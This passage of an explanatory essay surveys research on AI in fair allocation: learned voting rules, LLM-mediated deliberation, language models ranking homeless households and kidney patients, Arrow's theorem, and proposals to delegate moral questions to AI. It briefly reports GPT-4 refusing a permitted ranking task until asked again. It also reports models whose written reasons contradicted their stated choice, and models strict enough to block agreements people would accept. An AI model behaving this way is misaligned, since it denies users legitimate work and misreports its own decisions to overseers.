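After voting, players answered questions about the two rules, including which was fairer and which would make them better off. Expected personal gain was by far the strongest predictor of their votes, but judgments of fairness also predicted them. The preprint describes the voting as "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested." The simulated voters cared only about their own payouts, so the training did not reward a rule for being fair to others.

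Self-interested votes are still useful because they can reveal that a rule leaves most people worse off, which is a serious defect. But players voted after learning their endowments. If they had voted beforehand, each would have had a reason to consider how the rule treated every position.

The game was also short. People judged each rule after ten rounds, without an explanation of how it worked, and their endowments did not depend on earlier rounds. A rule that discouraged saving or made inequality grow over a lifetime could win such a vote. The 2025 experiment partly addresses this concern, because groups that played three games in a row under a learned rule earned more as they gained experience. But higher earnings do not establish that people would still have voted for the rule.

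The participants, recruited through crowdsourcing websites in Britain and the United States, did not know that software had designed one of the rules. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that knowing this, or hearing the rules explained, might have changed the votes. Tacchetti and colleagues add that people who know their behaviour will train a future rule may act strategically to influence it.

### From voting to deliberation

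Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (*Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, 2022) object to the name Democratic AI. They describe the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also requires leadership, organised groups and deliberation. People may change their preferences while deliberating, but a system that adds up existing preferences does not allow for this. They also worry that the label could make government by technical experts seem more legitimate.

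Koster and colleagues say they are offering a research method, not a proposal for "AI government," and that elected representatives should decide which policies to adopt. Three years later, Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training on votes gives only "a limited version of democracy." They hope that language models will help people reach agreement by talking as well as voting.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes one such system, the Habermas Machine. Participants write their opinions, and language models draft statements meant to capture common ground. The participants vote on the drafts and criticise the winner, and the models then revise it. Participants can therefore object to a proposal in their own words before the final vote, which players in the investment game could not do.

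A test with real money gives reasons for caution about AI mediation. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people discuss, in groups of three, how to divide $7,200 among nine charities. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the final donations. Language models led many of the five-minute discussions. The models did not significantly increase agreement. Participants preferred having them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, but transcripts and surveys showed no improvement in how equally people took part.

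The models also shifted the share given to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions in which the models had influenced the allocations.

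## Language models asked to rank people for scarce help

The language models in that experiment led discussions, and people decided where the money went. An official can also let a model decide, without saying what she means by priority. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "vibe prioritization," after "vibe coding," which means letting a model write software with little oversight. The researchers tested it on homeless services in St. Louis, where they could compare a model's choices with official scores and caseworkers' decisions.

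### How St. Louis ranks households

US federal policy requires homeless services to consider vulnerability when they allocate scarce housing. More than a thousand North American communities have used the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT) to assess it. A worker with little training asks, for example, where the person sleeps, whether she has been in hospital and whether anyone believes she owes them money. A fixed rubric turns the answers into a score. The tool has 35 questions for single adults, 54 for families and 41 for young people. St. Louis has also used a 25-question Risk/Medical Frailty Score.

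Critics say the VI-SPDAT is biased against some groups and oversimplifies complex needs, and it has since fallen out of favour. Caseworkers use the scores as guidance but don't have to follow them. Some of the same researchers found earlier that caseworkers who were free to choose sometimes gave intensive help to less vulnerable households that stood to gain more from it.

This is the conflict between need and expected benefit. The default rule in the *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) model always helps the household with lower welfare, even if the other would gain more. St. Louis therefore had two standards before anyone consulted a language model, one in its official scores and one in some of its caseworkers' decisions.

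### The most vulnerable or the most likely to do well

In 2022 Amanda Kube and her co-authors showed each of 458 people on a crowdwork website ten pairs of households based on St. Louis records. For each pair, participants chose which household would get transitional housing, which lasts longer and comes with a case manager, and which would get emergency shelter. Some participants saw only facts such as household size, income and disability. Others also saw a predicted risk (low, medium or high) that the household would need homeless services again within two years.

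Vulnerability-oriented participants gave the housing to the household at higher risk, and outcome-oriented participants gave it to the one at lower risk. The predictions strengthened whichever tendency a person already had and nudged undecided people towards favouring households that were likely to succeed. About a third of participants switched from vulnerability-oriented to outcome-oriented after an exercise in predicting outcomes.

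Pokharel and colleagues gave the same ten pairs to eight language models, asking about each pair ten times. The prompt described the two services and told the model to decide which household to "prioritize for transitional housing," but did not define priority. GPT-4 at first refused on the grounds that it was unqualified, so the researchers repeated the request until it answered.

When given only the risk predictions, each model consistently favoured one kind of household. Seven of the eight favoured the household at lower risk, while GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the one at higher risk 94 percent of the time. When given only the household facts, the models usually gave the same answer whenever a pair was repeated, but whether they favoured the household at higher or lower risk changed from one pair to the next. The lay participants had shown a similar pattern. Asking the models to predict outcomes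 first had little effect on their choices, although it had changed some people's choices.

Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the models behaved much like people without expertise, which is weak support for using them to do a caseworker's job. In the predictions-only test, seven models also tended to go against the policy's principle of putting the most vulnerable first. An agency that replaced GPT-3.5-turbo with one of the others could reverse its priorities even if it kept the same instructions.

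### Two lists from the same model

The main test used real questionnaire answers from 1,584 households assessed from 2021 to 2024. To protect the households' privacy, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which limited them to two small models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. Each model compared about 40 percent of all possible pairs of households. The Rank Centrality algorithm then turned the comparisons into a ranking. It simulates a walk that repeatedly moves from a household to one that beat it, and ranks households by how much time the walk spends at each.

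The researchers did this twice with each model. A correlation of 1 would mean identical lists, and 0 would mean no relation between them:

| | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 325 | 698 | 561 |
| Llama, first list against second | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek, first list against second | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama against VI-SPDAT (two lists) | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
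| DeepSeek against VI-SPDAT (two lists) | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

Correlations with the frailty score were also close to zero. For many households, ranking near the top depended on which run the agency used. The facts that drove the rankings changed too. Sleeping in a car shifted a family's rank slightly in one direction in Llama's first list and clearly in the opposite direction in its second. Unanswered questions also affected the rankings, although a blank may mean only that the interviewer was in a hurry.

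Most of the mismatch with the VI-SPDAT could be noise, because a model's lists can't closely match an official score if they hardly match each other. But all six of Llama's correlations with the score are negative. The VI-SPDAT measures vulnerability, whereas the prompt asked whom to prioritise. If Llama favoured households likely to do well, as most of the larger models did in the other test, its correlations would be slightly negative. The study can't separate this explanation from others.

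The official scores were themselves a weak benchmark. The researchers checked how often each ranking placed a household that received intensive help above one that did not. Guessing would do this half the time. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT did so 69 percent of the time, the frailty score 60 percent, Llama 62 percent and DeepSeek about 52 percent. For families and young people, every ranking scored between 51 and 57 percent. The decisions depend heavily on which homes are free on the day, so no score could predict them well, and the low figures are not evidence that the caseworkers chose badly.

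### Circular judgments and unstable lists

A year later, the same team's *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) separated two faults that the first study had mixed together, distinguishing contradictions within a single run from disagreement between runs. Within a single run, a model may put household A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. No list can match all three judgments, so their order depends on how the ranking algorithm resolves the contradiction.

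Either fault can occur without the other. If a program shuffled the households at random and then answered every comparison from that order, its answers would be consistent within each run, but it would produce a new list every time. Another program could prefer household A to B, B to C, and C to A in every run and always end with the same list.

The statisticians Kendall and Babington Smith devised a measure of the first fault in 1940, called the coefficient of consistency:

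*ζ* = 1 − (number of circular triples)/(largest possible number of circular triples).

The number of circles can be calculated from how many comparisons each household wins. If three households don't form a circle, exactly one of them beats the other two. A household that wins *s* comparisons beats *s*(*s* − 1)/2 pairs of others, so summing this over all households gives the number of triples without a circle. The remaining triples are circular. The largest possible number of circles among *n* households is *n*(*n*² − 1)/24 if *n* is odd and *n*(*n*² − 4)/24 if *n* is even.

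With five households there are ten triples, and at most five can be circular. Here are four possible sets of results:

| Comparisons won by each household | Triples without a circle | Circular triples | *ζ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 + 3 + 1 = 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 2, 2, 2, 0 | 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 0 |

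In the second row, the model's choices put one household first and another last, but form a circle among the three in between. In a large group, at most about a quarter of triples can be circular, so *ζ* is roughly one minus four times the circular share. Deciding every comparison by coin toss would make about a quarter of the triples circular and give a score close to zero.

For disagreement between runs, the researchers used Kendall's *τ*, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A *τ* of 0.9 means that 95 percent of pairs keep their order and 5 percent are reversed. The team went back to the St. Louis households and added 500 emergency patients from a Boston hospital. They tested three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training):

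| | DeepSeek *ζ* | DeepSeek *τ* | Llama *ζ* | Llama *τ* | Qwen *ζ* | Qwen *τ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.90 | between the other two | highest |
| Families | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Young people | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Emergency patients | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

In the homelessness data, between about 2 and 5 percent of triples were circular. Llama had the fewest circular triples in every dataset, and Qwen had the most stable lists. Pokharel and colleagues infer that no model is best on both measures. Their inference is convincing for families, but for emergency patients the three values of *τ* lie between 0.895 and 0.897. With only two runs per model, the order of those values could easily be due to chance.

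They suggest that an agency first run every possible comparison among about 30 people and calculate *ζ*. If *ζ* is low, the model's judgments conflict, and collecting more of them won't help. If *ζ* is high but the lists still differ from run to run, the agency needs more comparisons.

They also report that the share of circular triples stayed constant as the group grew. This doesn't support their conclusion that, contrary to the Bradley-Terry model, the language models' errors are not concentrated among close cases. They drew the smaller groups at random from the full set, and a random draw has the same share of circular triples on average, whatever caused them.

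### What changed between the two studies

One of the models, Llama-3-8B, was also used in the first study and did much better this time. Earlier, it had ranked the same St. Louis households from 40 percent of the pairs, and its lists had correlations between 0.13 and 0.25. Its new lists had a *τ* between 0.88 and 0.92. The change of measure doesn't explain the improvement, since *τ* usually comes out lower than the correlation used in the first study.

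Unlike the earlier prompts, the new ones defined what the models should look for. In the homelessness test, the more vulnerable household was the one more likely to need homeless services again within two years, even if it received help now. For the emergency patients, the prompt set out the five levels of the Emergency Severity Index, which triage nurses in American hospitals use to decide who must be seen first. Other changes also helped, so the definitions don't fully explain the improvement. The researchers had revised the prompts to make the answers more consistent, allowed ties, and asked for a short explanation of each choice. Still, the earlier instability was not a fixed property of the model.

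A model still occasionally named one household in the required format but gave reasons for choosing the other in its explanation. The researchers had a second model read the whole answer and extract a final decision, which could hide the contradiction from anyone who saw only the list. They measured only consistency, so the figures don't show whether a nurse would agree with the order of the emergency patients.

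### Kidney choices with little disagreement or doubt

Larger models can have the opposite problem of varying too little in their answers. *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave the kidney surveys described earlier to models such as GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In one survey, people and models chose between patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. The researchers gave each model 14 of these choices 60 times. People went against the majority in 17.3 percent of their answers, while the models departed from their own usual choices in only 0.2 to 6.2 percent.

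One figure measures disagreement between people, and the other measures variation between runs of one model. The researchers defend the comparison because a hospital that adopted a model would query that model repeatedly. The model would then apply the same view to every patient, including on questions that divide the public.

The models mostly shared people's preference for younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed, but some preferred patients with fewer dependants. They also combined considerations more rigidly than people did. In the survey with eight patient profiles, people generally put age before drinking but sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had had cancer. Regardless of the patients' other attributes, two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-2.0-Flash always chose the lighter drinker.

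The models agreed with people on the easy pairs from the stability study but often chose differently on the contested ones. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time. They also rarely chose a coin toss when offered one, and most remained decisive when the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information."

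Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new examples, partly fixed this. The researchers trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more decisions from each person. Accuracy rose from 54–58 percent to 69–77 percent. When a coin toss was among the possible answers, it rose from 41–46 percent to 56–66 percent. A simple decision tree trained only on these data did about as well as the best language model.

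Before training, none of the models ever chose to toss a coin. After training they often did, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had made a choice. They also failed to toss a coin in more than three-quarters of the cases where people did. Some errors were unavoidable because people differ in when they hesitate, and the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting. Even so, a doctor could not treat a coin toss from such a model as a reliable sign that a case was difficult.

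### When a patient's behaviour stops counting

A newer study found that models chose random selection far more often. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. In each scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and one has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet. The researchers asked the models whether that patient was responsible for the behaviour, for the illness and for going without the kidney. They also asked which patient should get the kidney, with random selection as an option.

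People and models gave almost identical average ratings of a patient's responsibility for the behaviour, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. Most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while the models overwhelmingly chose to decide at random and rated it unfair to let the behaviour determine who got the kidney. When a patient had no access to information about the risks, the models also lowered their ratings of her responsibility more sharply than people did.

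Extended reasoning brought most models closer to people's ratings of responsibility, but if anything it moved their allocations even closer to chance. Hosseini and colleagues interpret this as a stable moral commitment rather than a failure to think the problem through. The pattern held across the medical conditions and behaviours they tested. But the earlier kidney study, by some of the same researchers, found models that always favoured the lighter drinker and hardly ever tossed a coin.

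The newer study used different models, which may explain part of the contrast. The questions also differed. The earlier survey listed drinking among several facts about each patient, whereas in the newer study the researchers told the models that one patient received the treatment because of the other's behaviour, and asked directly whether this was fair. Question order is a less likely explanation, because the results were similar when the researchers asked each question separately. Whether a model counts drinking against a patient may therefore depend on how a hospital words its request.

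### Stricter than people about a fair share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested judgments about a collection of goods that, unlike a home or a kidney, can be divided among several people. They used an existing experiment in which 150 people each judged ten divisions of a pirate treasure. The participant is one of four pirates sharing ten items, and she knows what each item is worth to her. Depending on the version, she says either whether her share is acceptable or whether she would swap it for another pirate's. The researchers gave each model the same 1,500 questions in the same order.

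When choosing between fair and unfair, the models gave the same answer as the corresponding people 55 to 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, a small open model, matched people most often, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 matched them least often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model tested, reached 61 percent. Agreement was highest for very small and very large shares, which people also found easiest to agree on.

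The models ranked the criteria in roughly the same order as people but set a higher bar. The table gives the percentage of shares that each accepted. The last three rows use weaker guarantees, which theorists developed because an exactly fair division of whole items often doesn't exist:

| What the division guarantees | People | DeepSeek-70B | Phi-4 | GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody prefers another pirate's share | 81% | 82% | 97% | 100% |
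| Each share is worth at least a quarter of the total to its owner | 66% | 58% | 64% | 47% |
| Each share would reach a quarter with one more item | 48% | 42% | 21% | under 1% |
| Each share is worth at least what its owner could guarantee by making four piles and taking the worst | 46% | 42% | 19% | under 1% |
| Nobody would envy another share if one item were removed from it | 39% | 34% | 22% | 4% |

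In one question, the participant receives items worth $58 to her out of a treasure worth $241. Her share is just under a quarter ($60.25), and she values two of the other pirates' shares at $73 and $93. Many people would accept a share like hers, but a model that requires exact proportionality or freedom from envy would reject it. Han and colleagues warn that such strictness may look like caution but could block agreements that the people involved would have accepted.

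The models also took at least 80 percent of the chances to make a swap that benefited both sides, compared with 48 percent for people. People took 17 percent of the chances to help another pirate at their own expense, and most models took none.

The models applied different criteria depending on the question. Han and colleagues used another language model to label the written reasoning of three models. When a model saw only its own items and had to say whether they were acceptable, it usually checked whether they came to a quarter of the total. When it could swap, its reasoning was mostly about its own gain. In every version, the models tended to identify allocations in which nobody envied anyone. The researchers conclude that a deployed system gets a fairness criterion from how its designers pose the decision, even if nobody chose that criterion.

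All these judgments concern the participant's own share. A caseworker has no share and must choose between other people, often based on who needs help more. The experiment deliberately excluded need and merit. A model that chooses envy-free divisions of treasure when it receives a share could still rank homeless households in many different ways.

Fine-tuning was much less successful in the treasure study than in the kidney study. On the questions about whether a share was acceptable, Phi-4 went from mostly answering "No" to answering "Yes" every time. Its accuracy on those questions rose because most people had said yes, but it no longer distinguished between good and bad shares. Gemma-3-27B lost more than 40 percent of its accuracy on the swap questions, although training had raised its accuracy in the kidney study from 56 to 72 percent. The kidney study had 3,960 training examples about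 patients with three attributes, while the treasure study had 1,190, each with ten items to add up and compare. Han and colleagues blame the shortage of data and don't conclude that fine-tuning can't work.

### Consistent by whose standard

Some of these faults may disappear. Llama's lists became far more stable without a change of model, and larger models already give very uniform answers in the kidney surveys. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so the circular choices and unstable lists from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are poor evidence of how current models would behave. An agency could also run a model several times and average the lists.

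Greater consistency would not settle which standard a model should apply. Suppose one model always puts the household at higher risk of returning to homelessness first, and another always puts it last. Each has a *ζ* of 1 and produces the same list in every run, but their lists are in opposite order. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent. The treasure experiment suggests that capability alone won't bring models' standards closer to people's, since GPT-5.6-Terra applied one of the most uniform standards and was among the furthest from people in what it accepted.

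Scoring models on their allocations also requires a standard. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has language models distribute tasks or resources over many rounds in 63 simulated cases, with smaller models as the recipients. It measures efficiency by return on investment and fairness by the Gini index of inequality. A model that gave extra help to the neediest recipients could do badly on both, because the designers left need out of the score.

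The St. Louis follow-up shows how much one sentence in a prompt can affect a ranking. The researchers could copy a standard that nurses already use for emergency patients, but they wrote their own definition of vulnerability for homeless households. Their definition concerns the future, whereas the VI-SPDAT adds up present and past hardships. If the prompt had asked who would benefit most from a home, a capable model might have produced an equally stable list with different people at the top.

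## Whether a definition of fairness can be learned or must be chosen

An agency that does not want to define fairness itself could have a system learn a definition from people's judgments, as the food charity did. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) argues that designers would still have to make ethical choices, because people in any society hold many ethical views, and the one a system learns depends on how its designers set up the learning process.

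### What designers settle before a system can learn

Baum sorts the designers' decisions into standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). For an allocation system these become five questions, and in the earlier cases somebody had to answer them:

- Whose judgments count? In DeepMind's investment game, each of the four players had one vote and nobody else had any.
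- What do the judges see? The kidney exchange survey showed them a patient's age, drinking and health, but not whether she had dependants.
- What counts as an error? The models fitted to kidney choices treated a changed answer as random noise, not as a change of mind.
- How does the system combine the judgments? In the food charity's vote, each staff member had more influence than anyone else.
- Who may revise the result? The transplant network's board had the power to correct the points for blood type.

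The method of measurement alone can greatly change the result. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh present gains and losses against future ones. The discount rates ranged from −6 percent, which means that people value a future gain more than a present one, to infinity, which means that they give the future no weight. A transplant rule fitted to the negative rate would strongly favour patients who will live long with new lungs, while one fitted to the infinite rate would consider only immediate danger. Some of the spread arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum attributes much of it to the procedures.

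It is often unclear which measurement captures a person's real view. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that asks how she thinks she should drive will save energy. Designers could pick whichever method gives the better result, but they would then be relying on their own idea of what is better.

A system could also ask people to decide who should have a say and how to count their votes. But someone must first decide whom to ask and how to count the answers. Baum gives the example of women in the United States and elsewhere, who first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise finds that procedures for collective choice seem unable to settle these deeper questions.

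This weakens the usual reasons for learning ethics from the public. Designers may feel they have no right to impose their views, or may prefer not to think about ethics at all, but they impose some views just by setting up the procedure. They may also believe that a crowd will reach better results than a few engineers. Judging which results are better requires a standard, and taking that standard from the crowd would be circular.

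Learning is still useful, because people's answers can surprise the designers, just as the food charity's staff were surprised by how much driving the volunteers would tolerate. How the learning is set up matters only to the extent that it changes the result. If a hospital surveys different groups, counts their votes in several ways and always gets the same rule, nobody needs to argue about the counting. Designers who write the rule themselves are still choosing whose views count, because they count only their own.

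### Nine judges and three rules

Suppose a hospital asks nine judges how it should allocate a scarce treatment. It can treat the patient in greatest need (N), treat the patient who would benefit most (B) or hold a lottery (L). The judges rank the rules like this:

| Number of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | N | B | L |
| 3 | L | B | N |
| 2 | B | L | N |

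Under plurality voting, each judge names one rule and the rule with the most votes wins. The need rule wins with four votes, against three for the lottery and two for benefit.

A runoff eliminates the rule in last place, benefit, and the judges choose between the other two. Benefit's two supporters switch to the lottery, which beats need by five votes to four.

The Borda count gives a rule two points for each first place and one for each second place. Need gets 4 × 2 = 8 points, the lottery gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and benefit wins with 2 × 2 + (4 + 3) × 1 = 11.

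A system that had learned all nine rankings without error would still have three possible answers. Benefit beats need by five to four and the lottery by six to three. Need loses to both of the others, which is a good reason to distrust plurality voting here. But choosing benefit because it wins both comparisons relies on a further principle, that a rule which beats every rival should win, and sometimes no such rule exists.

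Suppose the three judges who favour the lottery swap their second and third choices. The judges now prefer need to benefit by seven to two, benefit to the lottery by six to three, and the lottery to need by five to four. Whichever rule the hospital adopts, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Circles appeared in the St. Louis tests because a model's choices were inconsistent, but here every judge is consistent and the circle appears only when the hospital combines their rankings.

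### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could avoid such trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions on a procedure that turns individual rankings into a collective one:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
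- Weak Pareto: if everyone ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others prefer.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when a finite group of people ranks more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions.

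Majority voting on pairs fails the social ordering condition, as the circle shows. The Borda count fails independence. In the original example, benefit has 11 points and need has 8. If the four judges who favour need moved the lottery up to second place, benefit would fall to 7 points, below need, even though no judge had changed how they rank need against benefit.

The nine-judge example shows only that three familiar methods disagree, but Arrow's theorem shows that no method using only rankings can satisfy all his conditions. Arrow called these conditions "value judgments." Collecting more rankings will not help a designer decide which one to give up, because that decision is also a value judgment.

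Arrow's theorem assumes that nobody can meaningfully compare the strength of one person's preference with that of another's. A system that collects ratings instead of rankings can avoid the theorem's result if it drops this assumption, but then somebody has to decide whether one judge's nine out of ten means the same as another's. Baum points to people who hold a value sacred and refuse to trade it off. If two of them disagree, a system that takes them at their word will record infinitely strong preferences for opposing outcomes.

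The judges may also differ less than the theorem allows for. In the original example, nobody put benefit last. When an odd number of judges rank three options and all agree that a particular option is not the worst, majority votes cannot form a cycle. A hospital can check whether its judges agree in this way, but it cannot assume that they do.

*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reports the broader conclusion that Arrow's theorem can be used to prove that no AI system can treat all its users and supervisors equally. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the Borda count gives each of the nine judges the same influence. The condition it fails is Arrow's independence condition.

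*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) argues against voting on values at all. A person may prioritise need in an emergency room and benefit in a job-training scheme, and a single vote or average would discard her knowledge of where each value applies. It would also ignore moral learning, in which people move from one set of values to another that they regard as wiser. The paper therefore proposes that designers record the contexts in which people apply each value. This would correct a fault in the nine-judge example, since the judges might have answered differently for dialysis and for flu vaccine. But designers would still have to decide whose judgement of which values are wiser should count.

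### The case for delegating the search

If every way of combining people's present views involves a disputed choice, perhaps a definition of fairness should not be based on those views. People also give different answers about the same two patients on different days, and the lung committee produced weights its members had not intended. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) addresses how society could agree on ethical principles when even ethicists cannot. It proposes learning a model of each voter and having the models vote. A supporter of delegation could conclude instead that answering the question requires a better ethicist.

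The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, estimates a chance of about 60 percent that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks that even if these systems failed to do so, they would probably come closer than people do.

His main argument starts from the fact that people know some things no experiment could prove, such as that the universe did not appear five minutes ago with false signs of great age. Evolution favoured people who reproduced, and their ability to do philosophy was a by-product, so engineers who aim at that ability should be able to go further. Philosophy also requires few physical experiments, so progress could be quick. And an advanced system might avoid familiar human errors, such as reacting about as strongly to a problem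 that affects a thousand people as to one that affects a million, an error that matters a great deal when dividing a health budget.

*Principle of epistemic deference* summarises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs would be more likely to be true than human ones.

Designers could delegate the question of what fairness is without first answering it, by specifying a procedure for finding the right values. Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. Pablo's wiki entry *Indirect normativity* gives the example of specifying an AI's values as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. *Superintelligence 14*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, describes the approach as outsourcing the hard intellectual work to the AI.

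The best-known proposal of this kind is an older one, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, which he would ask for if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky defines humanity's extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster," had become more like the people we want to be, and had developed further together.

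The system would act only where these extrapolated wishes cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and settled the wishes are as well as on how many people share them, so a clear, strong wish held by 10 percent of humanity might offset a confused, weak one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the system should stop or call a programmer.

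He meant this for a superintelligence that might shape the whole future, and nobody knows how to compute it. But the idea also applies on a smaller scale. For example, a system that extrapolated the views of people in the kidney interviews could distinguish between those who penalised past drinkers to protect the new organ and those who did so because they blamed the drinkers for their illness.

Yudkowsky also considered moral progress. People once regarded slavery as normal, and some present practices may look as bad to later generations. A system designed to work out what the Seattle dialysis committee would think after long reflection might have predicted the objections to judging patients by social worth. He also argues that it would be unfair for the programmers, who are ordinary people, to have a larger say in the outcome than anyone else.

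### Choosing an idealisation

Someone has to decide what "more reflective" or "better informed" means. Baum asks whether people should reflect alone or together, for how long, and what to do with any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky chose joint development, in the hope that social life makes people nicer. Baum answers that groups also suffer from groupthink and favour their own members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Long reflection can also lead to conclusions that most people find appalling. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out.

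In the St. Louis housing experiment, for example, predicting outcomes led some people to favour giving housing to those who would benefit most. The exercise may have taught them something relevant, or it may have made them focus on one consideration and neglect others. A designer who includes the exercise in the idealisation will move the result towards benefit. Another designer might move it towards need by having people work in a shelter for a month, and both could say they were giving people more information.

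Yudkowsky accepts the point: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He replies that the first procedure need only be satisfactory, because it can replace itself with a better one chosen by people's extrapolated selves. Different starting points might lead to the same end. If they led to different ends, he would accept any that gave people a good place to live.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because a procedure that firmly convinces people that benefit comes before need will probably also lead them to approve of the procedure. Their approval is therefore little evidence that it was the right one. Agreement between very different procedures would be better evidence. Almost any kind of reflection will lead people to reject a rule that assigns flats by hair colour, so the choice of procedure hardly matters for such rules. But philosophers have reflected on need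 and benefit in many different ways without agreeing on which comes first.

### Checking the answer

A city can check its eviction predictions by counting evictions a year later, but no later event will show whether it should have given need more weight than benefit. Bentham's Bulldog regards this lack of a direct test as the biggest part of the challenge and describes two ways to proceed without one.

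One proposal relies on people's ability to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for disagreeing, and engineers would use the grades to improve the systems. Each improved generation would then grade the next. If separately trained systems converged on the same answer, that would be a reason to trust it.

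The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other. Engineers would train several systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the moral questions of the system that did best.

Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges how each could fail. An ideal follower of Kant and an ideal utilitarian might reason equally well and never agree, in which case grading their reasoning would not decide between them. Good forecasting habits might not carry over to ethics, where the conclusion may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Convergence is also ambiguous, because systems trained on much the same human writing could agree for that reason alone.

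Designers could instead show people the predicted outcome and let them reject it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge," who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. But he worries about letting people of an earlier time veto a later one. Many Americans of 1800 would have recoiled from the America of 2000, including some of its moral improvements. A judge who may reject whatever shocks her might therefore block progress, but requiring her to accept it would remove the check she was meant to provide.

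### A correct rule without authority

Even if a system found the right rule for allocating livers, a patient who was denied one could accept that the rule was correct and still ask why the hospital was entitled to impose it on her. Yudkowsky sees a similar problem between people. He thinks a good friend would not act on Fred's supposed volition beyond the point where Fred would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks an AI needs different precautions, partly because an extremely powerful AI could cause a disaster by obeying a request literally.

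Supporters of delegation can reply that people already live under rules they did not write and cannot assess, such as guidelines on drug doses, and could authorise a system to set a fairness rule in the same way. This is a good answer to the view that each patient must approve each rule. But the rule's authority then comes from people's authorisation, not from its being correct, and people can hardly continue to authorise a rule they cannot inspect or withdraw. Drug doses also differ from fairness rules in that doctor and patient usually want the same result, and a trial can show that a dose was wrong.

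### Whether there are facts about fairness

How far people can delegate the definition of fairness to an AI system depends partly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or agrees to. If some of these truths are about fairness, a system might discover them, and a public vote would be a poor way to find them for the same reason that it would be a poor way to find the distance to the moon.

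Even so, realism would not settle how much to delegate. Machines, like people, might be unable to discover the facts. The facts might also be imprecise. Urgency could matter in allocating lungs even if there is no fact about whether its weight should be 25 or 27 percent. And one of the facts might be that people are entitled to take part in decisions about what they owe each other.

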